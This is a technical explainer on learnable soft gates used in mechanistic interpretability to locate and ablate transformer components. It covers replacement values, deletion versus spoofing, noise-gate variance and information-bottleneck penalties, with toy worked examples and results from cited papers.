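# Learnable soft gates for locating and ablating transformer components

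## What it means to put a gate on part of a transformer

A learnable soft gate is a number between 0 and 1 that an experimenter attaches to one part of a trained neural network. At 1 the part works as before, at 0 an uninformative value replaces its output, and in between the rest of the network receives a blend of the two. Researchers put such gates on many parts of a transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all current language models) and train only the gates, keeping the model's weights fixed. Training closes as many gates as possible while preserving the model's ability to do a particular task, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. The gates that stay open mark the parts that seem necessary for the task. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

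### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total is the *residual stream*, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as simply the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far:

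stream after layer L = x₀ + Σ (attention output + MLP output), over layers 1 to L

(The formula leaves out normalisation steps, which are roughly a rescaling on any fixed input.) The model computes one score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary from the final total, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. Each layer contains several *attention heads* that run in parallel. A head computes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it has access to, with weights that depend on the text. The result is a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, which a matrix called the *output projection* expands to the size of the residual stream. The usual presentation stacks the heads' short vectors and multiplies the stack by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that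 this matrix splits into one block per head, so the layer's output is a sum with one term for each head. Gating a head scales its short vector, and therefore its term in the sum, without changing the layer's other terms.

An *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token position separately. It expands the position's vector into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the *neurons*.

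An *activation* is the output of a part on a particular input, which is a vector for a head or a block and a single number for a neuron. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next. A *component* is any part that can carry a gate: a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or an *edge*, which is a connection from one part's output to another part's input.

### Ablation and circuits

An *ablation* tests what a component does by replacing its activation with something uninformative, in the simplest case zero, and comparing the model's output with that of a normal run. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect as M(normal run) − M(altered run), where M is any number that measures the behaviour. A common test case is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which M is often the logit of the correct name,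 "Mary", minus the logit of "John".

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ablated the 96 encoder heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. Translation quality changed by a statistically significant amount for only 8 heads, and for 4 of those it improved. They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". Two heads can each be dispensable because the other is there, and ablating them one at a time will not reveal this. When Michel et al. removed heads cumulatively, starting with those they estimated to matter least, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of the heads of BERT (a text model from Google), before performance fell sharply. Testing every combination is infeasible, since the version of BERT in that experiment has 144 heads and therefore more than 10⁴³ subsets.

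The goal is to find a *circuit*, a subset of components that reproduces a behaviour when everything else is ablated. Its *faithfulness* is how closely its output matches the full model's. Such a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and it is also necessary if ablating it impairs the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once. Soft gates make it possible to search for circuits without enumerating subsets. They replace the binary choice to keep or ablate each component with a number, and gradient descent adjusts these numbers for all the components together.

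### The gate

Write h for a component's activation and r for the *replacement value*, which may be zero, an average, random noise or something else again. A gate g passes on

g·h + (1 − g)·r

When g = 1, the gated output is h. When g = 0, it is r, and the gate performs ordinary *hard ablation*. If r is zero, the formula reduces to multiplying h by g.

A toy layer with two heads shows what this does. Its residual stream has only two numbers, which are the scores for "Mary" and "John". At the last word, the stream entering the layer is (0.5, 2.0), so "John" has the higher score. Head 1 has an activation of 3 and an output projection of (1, 0), so it adds 3 to the score for "Mary" and nothing to the score for "John". Head 2 has an activation of 1 and a projection of (0.5, 0.5), so it adds 0.5 to both scores. The total is (4.0, 2.5). The score for "Mary" is now higher by 1.5, and softmax gives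 "Mary" a probability of 0.82.

Now put a gate on head 1, and let the replacement be r = 1 (say, the head's average over other sentences).

| Gate on head 1 | What the head passes on | Scores (Mary, John) | Probability of Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1·3 + 0·1 = 3 | (4.0, 2.5) | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5·3 + 0.5·1 = 2 | (3.0, 2.5) | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0·3 + 1·1 = 1 | (2.0, 2.5) | 0.38 |

Closing the gate flips the answer. Closing a gate on head 2 instead, with r = 0, gives (3.5, 2.0), so Mary still leads by 1.5. Head 2 adds to the stream, but the choice between the names doesn't depend on it.

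(A real model has more layers on top. Later components take the altered stream as their input and compute something different from it, so the effect of a gate is usually more than one missing term in a sum.)

For a head, the gate normally acts on the short vector just before the output projection, as in *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025). Because the projection is linear, a gate just after it would have the same effect, provided the replacement value goes through the same matrix. On an MLP, the gate can act on the block's whole output or on single neurons. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gates single neurons, multiplying each by its own mask value before the down-projection. It trains the neuron masks separately from the head masks because there are roughly a hundred times as many neurons as heads.

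A gate on an edge weakens a component's output for only one later component, the receiver, whereas a gate on a head weakens the head's output for every later component. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) builds each receiver's input as a sum over all earlier sources, with a separate gate for each source and receiver. The number of gates therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

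Gates also differ in how widely they apply. Nam and colleagues train one number per head and use it for every token of every example in a dataset, so the gates describe a task. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020), which studies image classifiers, fits a new set of gates to each image, one for every entry in a layer's activations, so they describe a single decision. Schulz and colleagues also tried training a second network to predict the gates from the image, which avoids fitting them separately for each one.

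### Freeze, train, read

Nearly all the methods share one recipe. The experimenter freezes the model's weights, attaches the gates, and uses gradient descent to lower a loss of the form

loss = (how much of the behaviour is lost) + λ·(how open the gates are)

where λ sets the price of an open gate. The second term is the *gate penalty*. Without it nothing would push a gate shut on a head like head 2 above, since the behaviour is the same either way.

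In the toy layer, let the first term of the loss be −ln of Mary's probability, and let each fully open gate add a penalty of 0.1. With both gates open, the loss is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. Closing only head 2 lowers it to 0.30, while closing only head 1 raises it to 1.07. Training should therefore end with head 1 open and head 2 closed, which is the right answer here, but this result depends on the size of the penalty. Once the penalty for an open gate exceeds about 0.36, head 1's gate starts to close as well, and at 0.8 its best setting is about 0.45. An open gate therefore means that the head is worth keeping at this λ, and a half-open gate may reflect the penalty as much as the head.

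The first term varies from method to method. Nam and colleagues reward the model for giving high probability to the correct text, so training will shut a head that was hurting performance. Bian and colleagues penalise any difference between the gated model's output distribution and the original model's, which discourages shutting that head because even an improvement changes the output. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) instead looks for a small set of heads whose removal restores the model's preference for the right answer over a distractor in the prompt, and its penalty applies to each head removed.

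Trained gates take fractional values, but a circuit is a list of components, so most work ends by choosing which components to keep. Bian and colleagues keep the k components with the largest gates. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) builds this choice into the search by making every mask select exactly k heads, which came to between 2.8% and 4.2% of all heads in the three models it covers. The whole procedure takes little compute by the standards of the field. Gates on heads need one trainable number per head, and Nam and colleagues report fitting them in minutes on models with billions of parameters.

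Freezing the model's weights lets us read the trained gates as facts about the original model. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained gates on the encoder heads of a translation model while also training the encoder's weights. They froze the decoder (the half of the model that produces the translation) so that it could not learn to do the work of the pruned heads, but other heads in the encoder still could. Their result is therefore good evidence about how few heads suffice after some retraining, but weaker evidence about which heads the model had been using before.

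### Architectural gates and probes

The word "gate" was already taken. In an LSTM, a recurrent network that predates the transformer, gates computed from the current input decide how much of the network's memory to keep. Gated attention scales the output of an attention layer in a similar way. Many current transformers have gated MLP blocks, where one projection of the input multiplies another entry by entry: activation(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x). All of these are part of the model. They learn together with its other weights, and the network won't work properly without them. Voita and colleagues mark the difference by noting that their own gates, "unlike usual gates", do not depend on the input. That fits most of the later work but not the per-picture gates of Schulz and colleagues, so the safer test is who put the gate there. An experimenter adds an analysis gate after training and can delete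 it again, which leaves the model exactly as it was. The two kinds can sit side by side. Meta's Llama 3 models have gated MLP blocks, and they are the models on whose heads Nam and colleagues train their gates. (To add to the confusion, the introspection study uses "gate heads" for certain attention heads that influence whether a model reports a change to its own activations. Those are heads, with no gate in the present sense.)

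A *probe*, unlike a gate, is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and learns to predict some property from them, such as each word's part of speech. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the probe doesn't change the model's computation. Nam and colleagues therefore call such findings correlational.

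The probe may also do the learning itself. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) tested this by comparing a standard probe with a search for a subset of BERT's neurons that could do the task, with everything else set to zero and a simple classifier on top. On the trained model, the subset beat the probe on all three tasks tried. For recognising names in text, its F1 score was 87.9 against the probe's 84.8. On a copy with all its weights reset to random values, where there was nothing to find, the probe still reached 53.3 and the subset only 30.8. In part-of-speech tagging, however, the subset did slightly better than the probe on the randomised networks, where a lower score is better. Still, selecting from what a model already has seems to leave less room to learn the task from scratch than training a new network on top of it.

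### Origins

Gates on heads go back to the two 2019 papers. Michel and colleagues gave each head a mask of 0 or 1 but did not train it. They scored each head by the slope of the loss with respect to its mask while the mask was open, which takes less computation than removing the head but only estimates the effect. The estimate can be far off. In the toy layer, the slope for head 1 is 0.36, but closing its gate raises the loss by 0.77. Voita and colleagues trained their gates as random variables that tend to settle at 0 or 1. They removed 38 of 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, the usual score for translation quality. The last heads to go were those with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word. In 2020 Schulz and colleagues introduced the *noise gate*, whose replacement value is random noise with the same mean and variance as the activation. They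 used it to measure, in bits, how much each region of a picture contributed to an image classifier's decision.

The two strands came together in work on language models. Bian and colleagues put noise gates on the heads and edges of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and Nam and colleagues used plain multiplicative gates to sort the heads of Llama 3 models into helpful, harmful and irrelevant ones. By 2026, Barez and colleagues were listing learned masks as a separate approach to circuit discovery, alongside direct intervention and gradient-based estimates. *MechRL* (2026) points out that researchers still train each mask from scratch for a single behaviour, and nothing carries over to the next one.

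## What a closed gate puts in place of the activation

The damage from closing a gate depends on both what the component was doing and what the experimenter put in its place. In the toy layer, closing head 1 with r = 1 lowered Mary's probability from 0.82 to 0.38. Closing the same head with r = 0 would have lowered it to 0.18, and with r = 2.5 only to 0.73.

### Six replacement values

Write h(x) for a component's activation on input x. These are the values in common use:

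| Replacement | What r is on input x | Does r depend on x? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | No |
| Mean | The average of h over a dataset | No |
| Matched noise | A random draw from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of h | No |
| Resampling | h(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random | No |
| Counterfactual | h(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited copy of x | Yes |
| Learned constant | The fixed value a* that gives the lowest average loss | No |

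Zero is the easiest replacement to implement. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, multiplies the output of each head and MLP block by 0 or 1 before it enters the residual stream.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compute a separate mean activation for each token position from 20,000 prompts. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, which reveals information about the prompt. They therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also leave the first position alone, because it holds the same padding token in every prompt and can't distinguish them.

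A counterfactual prompt keeps most of x and changes the part that matters for the task. For the sentence about Mary and John, the usual edit swaps in other names. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses such edits throughout. It cites the argument that a component then takes only values that some input would actually produce, which isn't true of noise or constants. It also notes that the edit largely defines the task. If the edit replaces a name with a random one, the experiment is about choosing the right name over a random name, which is not quite the same as producing the right name.

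Li and Janson proposed replacing the activation with a learned constant, which they call *optimal ablation*. They start from the mean and use gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original's. For an attention head, the constant replaces the short vector before the output projection, because a constant fitted after the projection could write to directions of the residual stream that the head can't reach. In GPT-2 small, this adds 64 trained numbers per head if every token position shares one constant. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the same constant for every position and sends it to every later component.

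### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt the model's performance. *Deletion* removes the information about the input that h(x) carried to later layers, and *spoofing* inserts misleading information. A replacement that spoofs may make the model treat x as a different input, or it may conflict with what the remaining components encode and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

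They illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. If the component's information is merely missing, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information based on the natural logarithm). If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer with full confidence, and the loss is infinite.

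The toy layer shows a milder form. Suppose head 1 outputs 3 on half the sentences in a dataset and −1 on the other half, while everything else in the layer stays as it was. The intact model gives Mary a probability of 0.82 on the first half and 0.08 on the second. The head's mean is 1 and its variance is 4. Closing its gate then costs:

| Replacement for head 1 | Average KL divergence from the intact model (nats) |
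|---|---|
| Learned constant (1.29) | 0.32 |
| Mean (1) | 0.33 |
| Zero | 0.50 |
| Matched noise | 0.69 |
| Resampling | 0.74 |

The replacement in every row removes the same information, which is the half a sentence belongs to. The learned constant makes the model give Mary 0.45 every time, the average of 0.82 and 0.08, which is the best answer available without that information. So 0.32 is the damage from deletion here, and anything above it comes from spoofing. Resampling does more than twice as much damage because half the time it gives the model the value for the other kind of sentence.

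### Why the best constant sets the floor

Li and Janson define a *total ablation* as one that replaces the activation with a value, constant or random, that is statistically independent of the input. They prove that the best constant never does worse than any other total ablation.

To prove this, let L(a) be the average loss over the dataset when the replacement is always a. A total ablation draws its replacement at random, independently of the input, so the inputs that receive a given a are a fair sample of all inputs, and their average loss is L(a). The overall loss is therefore an average of L(a) over the values drawn, which can't be lower than the minimum, L(a*).

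The theorem covers only replacements that are independent of x, so it excludes counterfactual replacements, which change with x. When the edit swaps the names but keeps the rest of the sentence, the replacement keeps all the information about the sentence's structure, so a head that tracks only structure will hardly seem to matter. The theorem also concerns the true minimum, which gradient descent may not find. The best constant for a head depends on which other components are closed, so a circuit's constants all need to be fitted together. This is fairly easy with soft gates because the constants can train alongside the gates, as they do in uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's gate-training method.

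The mean is the best constant if everything after the component is linear and the loss is squared error. In the toy layer, only a softmax comes after the head, so the mean does nearly as well as the learned constant. But a real transformer has many nonlinear layers between a component and the loss.

Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement matters on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks separately with each kind of replacement, and compared the losses.

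| Replacement | Mean loss per component | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Learned constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, nearly nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation comes from the inserted zero rather than the missing information. The last column suggests that this inflates some components' scores more than others, which makes the scores less reliable for comparing components. The column compares two methods' rankings of the components, and zero ablation ranks them rather differently from counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson regard as the best of the earlier measures of deletion. The learned constant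 comes closest to counterfactual ablation's ranking without needing a hand-made edit for every prompt.

The median component's loss is about the same under either method, but the average loss is eight times higher with counterfactuals, so a minority of components must account for the difference. These are likely the ones that carry the names themselves, since a counterfactual replaces "Mary" with another name rather than just removing it.

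A low loss under optimal ablation shows that the model *can* manage without a component's information, but not that it was doing so before the ablation. Li and Janson concede that their method may bring out mechanisms the model wasn't using, though they think a model is unlikely to keep many of those in reserve. But the model does keep quite a few for this task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three heads that mainly write the correct name lowers that name's lead over the wrong name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Every kind of ablation has this problem, but a replacement chosen to minimise the loss is especially likely to hide it.

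Spoofing can also be treated as part of what an ablation should measure, rather than as contamination. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which any value an irrelevant component takes during pretraining should work in its place. By that standard, the extra loss from resampling shows that the behaviour depends on the component. In practice the paper uses means. It acknowledges earlier objections that means can push a model into unfamiliar states and remove variation it depends on, but argues that the loss in faithfulness is tolerable. The learned constant is better for finding where the necessary information flows, but resampling is needed to support the claim that a component could do anything without affecting the task.

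### Why the noise has to match

With a constant replacement c, a half-open gate shrinks the signal but doesn't remove any information, because c is known and h can be computed exactly from the output 0.5·h + 0.5·c. If the replacement is random noise, later layers can't recover h precisely, and the output carries less information about h as the gate closes. This makes it possible to put an upper bound on the information that gets through, which is the main attraction of noise gates.

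The noise needs to match the activation's usual mean and standard deviation so that it stays in the activation's normal range. Schulz and colleagues reason that the network is already trained, so its later layers work properly only on inputs of roughly the usual size. If a component's values stay close to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would fall about 50 of the component's standard deviations away from the values the next layer normally receives.

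The noise matches the real activations only one dimension at a time, because Schulz and colleagues draw each entry of the vector independently from its own Gaussian. Suppose two entries of a head's output are always equal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A later neuron that takes their difference gets 0 on every real input. Replacing the entries with independent noise of the same mean and variance gives that neuron an input with variance 2. A neuron that takes their sum normally gets an input with variance 4, but with the noise the variance drops to 2.

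Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that independence generally won't hold, and show that the error only makes their estimate of the information too high. But later layers still receive noise unlike their usual input. Drawing the whole vector from a Gaussian with the activation's full covariance matrix would fix both neurons in the example. For a 64-number head, the matrix has only 2,080 distinct entries to estimate. The Gaussian would still miss the shape of the distribution. Head 1 above outputs 3 or −1, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance mostly gives values in between.

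### A half-open gate loses half the variance

Matching the noise to the activation guarantees the right variance when the gate is fully open or fully closed. In between, it doesn't. Let h and the noise ε be independent, each with variance σ². Multiplying a quantity by g multiplies its variance by g², and the variances of independent quantities add, so

Var(g·h + (1 − g)·ε) = g²σ² + (1 − g)²σ² = [g² + (1 − g)²]·σ²

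At g = 0.5 the bracket is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

| Gate | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the mix, relative to h | 1 | 0.82 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |

Schulz and colleagues warn that the mix generally won't have the same variance as the activation, which they attribute to their gates depending on the input. But the formula shows that a gate with one fixed value for all inputs has the same problem.

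The missing variance matters because of layer normalisation. Before each attention layer or MLP block, the model rescales the residual stream at every token to a standard size, so if a gate shrinks one component's output, normalisation makes everything in the stream larger. Layer normalisation measures the spread across the entries of one vector, whereas the formula measures the spread across inputs and noise draws, but the two are about the same when a vector has hundreds of entries with means near zero.

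Suppose a component contributes a variance of 1 to a stream whose other parts contribute 3. Normalisation then divides the stream by √4 = 2. A half-open noise gate on the component lowers the divisor to √3.5 ≈ 1.87, so all the other parts reach the next layer about 7% stronger. A shut gate that substitutes a constant lowers it to √3 ≈ 1.73, making them 15% stronger, while a shut noise gate leaves the divisor at 2. Gong and colleagues note that this kind of rescaling is known to be part of how transformers compensate for ablations, and they found that holding the normalisation fixed showed more clearly which heads were backups.

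Each gate's effect also depends on the other gates. If every component that writes to the residual stream has a half-open noise gate, the whole stream shrinks to 71% of its usual size, and normalisation scales it back up by a factor of 1.41. Each component's signal then arrives at 0.5 × 1.41 ≈ 0.71 of its normal strength. The effect of a gate at 0.5 can therefore change during training, since many gates may be half-open early on but most have settled by the end.

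A mix that preserves the variance avoids this:

μ + √g·(h − μ) + √(1 − g)·(ε − μ)

where μ is the mean that h and ε share. The variance is now gσ² + (1 − g)σ² = σ² at every setting. The mean has to come out before scaling, or a half-open gate would inflate it by 41%. Gate values from the two formulas aren't interchangeable, however. At g = 0.9 the signal makes up 90% of the variance in this version and 99% in the ordinary one, so the same number describes a noisier gate. (The square roots have infinite slope at 0 or 1, but computing g with a sigmoid, as Schulz and colleagues do, cancels this.)

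### Adding noise is a different operation

Some methods add noise to the activation without scaling it down, using h + ε instead of g·h + (1 − g)·ε. In Li and Janson's terms, this is only a *partial ablation*, since the result still depends on the input. More noise hides more of the signal but also makes the vector larger. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the activation, the signal still accounts for a tenth of the variance, and the result's standard deviation is more than three times the activation's. A noise gate scales the activation down as it adds noise, which lets it remove the information and keep the vector within its normal range once the gate is fully closed.

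Causal tracing adds noise of this size. Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", it corrupts the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers bring back the answer "Paris". In GPT-2-XL, Li and Janson compared this method with a version that replaces the subject's vectors with a learned constant. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3%, and the constant reduced it to 8.7%. The difference is consistent with some information about the subject surviving the noise.

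The constant also showed more clearly which layers matter. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the best window with added noise recovered 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to play little part, recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

### Two hard cases

Suppose head 1 gave almost the same output on every sentence, either 2.9 or 3.1. Replacing that output with zero lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.82 to 0.18, so the head looks vital. Replacing it with its mean of 3 leaves the probability at 0.82. Matched noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and most draws leave the probability between 0.80 and 0.83, so the head looks useless with either the mean or the noise.

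*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains such disagreements by splitting a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean on a particular input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. The head in this example behaves like a fixed bias that later layers rely on but that carries no information about the sentence. Zero ablation is the right test of whether one could delete the head to save computation, but it gives the wrong answer about where the model gets its information. The multiplicative gates that Nam and colleagues train would stay open on such a head, but an open gate doesn't show that the head detects anything.

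The choice between replacing an activation with zero and replacing it with a mean can matter in real models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tried both on the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical rule and compared the drops in accuracy. In most models the two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 or above, because the means were close to zero and the two replacements were practically the same. In GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The mean was a single average over units in all layers, which is a cruder replacement than a mean for each component. The choice seems to matter most in GPT-2, the model used in much of the early work on circuits.

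When a task depends on how a head's output varies, the choice between zeros and means matters less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance dropped by 40.6 with zeros and by 36.3 with means, a difference well within the spread between repeated runs.

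The other hard case is a head whose output feeds a component that responds to unusual values. If the earlier head that outputs 3 or −1 feeds a later neuron that fires only on inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, the neuron never fires on real text. Replacing the head's output with its mean, 1, makes the neuron fire on every sentence, although the mean is supposed to be the neutral choice. Matched noise makes it fire on about 20% of draws, while zero and resampling never do. The learned constant of 1.29 would also make it fire, but refitting the constant with the neuron in place would move it to about 1.5, where the loss is still 0.32.

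Resampling seems to work best here because it uses only values that the head produces, but a value that is normal for one head may still not fit with the others. Li and Janson point out that the activations in a layer nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination that is new to the model. They compared two tasks. In one, every prompt follows the template "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", and the model has to continue with a later year. A resampled activation comes from a sentence with the same words in nearly all the same places, and the loss was fairly low. The indirect-object prompts come in several templates, so a head's output at "store" may be replaced by its output at "argument" from a differently built sentence, and the loss was much higher. Counterfactual prompts avoid most of these mismatches by keeping the template, but they aren't possible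 for every task. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so the replacements no longer line up.

No replacement works in every case, so an easy precaution is to keep the chosen heads fixed and measure their effect with more than one replacement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this by comparing outright removal with patching in two directions, and reports the dependence on the replacement as a result.

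## What it costs to keep a gate open

As head 2 in the toy layer showed, a gate on an unused component won't close unless the loss includes a penalty. Without one, the gate on a component that helps even slightly would also end up fully open, and only the gates on harmful components would close.

Schulz and colleagues put noise gates on one layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with every gate starting at 0.993. With a very small penalty, the lowest they report, the trained gates let through more information than at the start (3.174 per number in the layer, up from 2.500). With a penalty ten times larger, the figure fell to 0.525.

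The toy layer's penalty was a constant multiplied by the gate's value. But that value has no natural unit, and a gate at 0.5 may not let through half of anything. With a noise gate, we can penalize something more meaningful: how much information about the original activation remains available to later layers.

### The information bottleneck

The idea comes from the *information bottleneck*, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. Suppose we want to predict Y from X, but only through an intermediate variable Z. A good Z contains a lot of information about Y and as little as possible about X:

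maximise I(Y; Z) − λ·I(X; Z)

Here I is *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the two are independent. The result of a fair coin flip carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit. The weight λ again sets the penalty, now per nat.

Schulz and colleagues insert such a bottleneck into an already trained network. Z is the output of the noise gates, z = g·h + (1 − g)·ε. The ordinary classification loss replaces the first term, and the second becomes the information that z carries about the activation h.

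### Deriving the cost

The derivation starts with a single number h, with mean μ and variance σ². Its mutual information with the gate's output is

I(h; z) = average over h of KL( p(z|h) ‖ p(z) )

where p(z|h) is the distribution of the output when h is known, and p(z) is its distribution when h isn't. If the gate is closed, the two are the same and the information is zero.

In the first distribution, h is fixed and only the noise varies, so z is Gaussian with mean g·h + (1 − g)·μ and standard deviation (1 − g)·σ. The second distribution is intractable because it averages over every activation the network might produce.

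Schulz and colleagues therefore replace p(z) with a Gaussian q(z) that has mean μ and variance σ², which is exactly what a closed gate outputs. The effect of this substitution follows from multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm:

average of KL( p(z|h) ‖ q(z) ) = I(h; z) + KL( p(z) ‖ q(z) )

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side, called the *information cost*, is an upper bound on the mutual information, which measures how much information gets through.

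Both distributions on the left are now Gaussian, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians has a standard formula:

KL = ln(s₂/s₁) + [s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²]/(2s₂²) − ½

The standard deviations are s₁ = (1 − g)·σ and s₂ = σ, and the means differ by g·(h − μ). Substituting these gives

cost for a given h = −ln(1 − g) + ((1 − g)² − 1)/2 + g²(h − μ)²/(2σ²)

The last term increases the penalty for unusual activations. At g = 0.5, the penalty is 0.318 nats for an activation equal to its mean and 1.443 nats for one three standard deviations away. This is the form that matters when each image has its own gates. Schulz and colleagues add up the penalties at each location in the layer to get a heatmap of where the information flows.

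For a gate that stays the same over a whole dataset, we need the average over h. The average of (h − μ)² is σ², by definition, so the last term becomes g²/2 and the whole expression simplifies to

average cost = −ln(1 − g) − g + g²

This step uses only the mean and variance of h, so it holds whatever the shape of its distribution.

### How close the bound is

If h is also Gaussian, the mutual information is exactly ½ ln(1 + g²/(1 − g)²), where the fraction is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance.

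| Gate | Information cost (nats) | Exact value for a Gaussian activation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.443 | 0.347 |
| 0.9 | 2.213 | 2.203 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 4.595 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The bound is very close for nearly open gates. For nearly closed gates, it can be up to three times too high, though the amounts are tiny. The gap arises because a half-open gate loses variance, and q doesn't include that loss. With the variance-preserving mix, q is exact for a Gaussian activation, so there is no gap and the penalty is −½ ln(1 − g).

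The gap can be much larger when the activation isn't Gaussian. The version of head 1 that outputs 3 or −1 with equal probability can carry at most 0.69 nats, because its output has only two possible values. Yet its information penalty is 2.213 nats at a gate of 0.9 and infinite at a gate of 1.

Correlations between a vector's entries add to the overestimate. If two Gaussian entries are always equal, the penalty for half-open gates on both is 0.886 nats, but the two outputs together carry only 0.549 nats. For a head with 64 output entries and a single gate at 0.9, the penalty is about 142 nats. But over a fixed set of 200 prompts, the head's output at the last word can't carry more than ln 200 ≈ 5.3 nats about which prompt the model is processing.

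Schulz and colleagues see measuring in bits as an advantage because it provides an absolute scale for comparing different inputs and models. That's true for low values, since a value near zero means that almost no information gets through. But a high value is only an upper bound, and the actual amount may be far lower.

### Infinite at one end, flat at the other

The slope of the average cost is g/(1 − g) + 2g. It is zero for a closed gate, 2 at g = 0.5, 10.8 at g = 0.9, and about 101 at g = 0.99.

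The penalty becomes infinite at g = 1, so no gate stays fully open when the penalty's weight is above zero, no matter how important the component is. This makes sense for a continuous activation, since a real number without noise could carry unlimited information. A trained value of 0.97 is therefore not evidence that the model uses only 97% of a component.

At the other end, the penalty stops pushing as the gate approaches zero. A component with even a slight benefit will therefore keep its gate slightly open. Suppose the benefit of a component grows in proportion to its gate, and the price is 1. The gate settles where the slope of the cost equals the benefit per unit of gate:

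| Benefit per unit of gate | Where the gate settles |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.89 |

Training with this penalty gives each component a graded score rather than cleanly separating open gates from closed ones, so someone still has to choose the threshold.

### Results on image classifiers

The full objective of Schulz and colleagues is

loss = classification loss + λ·(information cost, added up over the layer)

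The sum runs over all k numbers in the layer, so it is usually larger than the classification loss by several orders of magnitude. They therefore choose λ in multiples of 1/k. For ResNet-50, with gates fitted separately to each image, the results were:

| Price λ | Information per number in the layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | – | 0.760 |
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 1.000 |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 0.963 |
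| 1/k | 0.248 | 1.000 |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 0.984 |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 0.427 |

(The information column is best read as relative. For the starting gate of 0.993, the formula above gives 5.000 nats, or 7.2 bits, whereas the published starting value is 2.500.)

Accuracy rose far above that of the original network because the loss rewards the *correct* label. For images that the network used to get wrong, training could close the gates on evidence for the wrong answer, which Schulz and colleagues describe as suppressing negative evidence. The open gates for such an image therefore show which evidence would have supported the right answer, and don't explain the answer the original network gave. When they instead trained a second network to predict the gates for new images without the label, accuracy was 0.735 with a penalty on open gates of 1/k and 0.660 with a penalty of 10/k.

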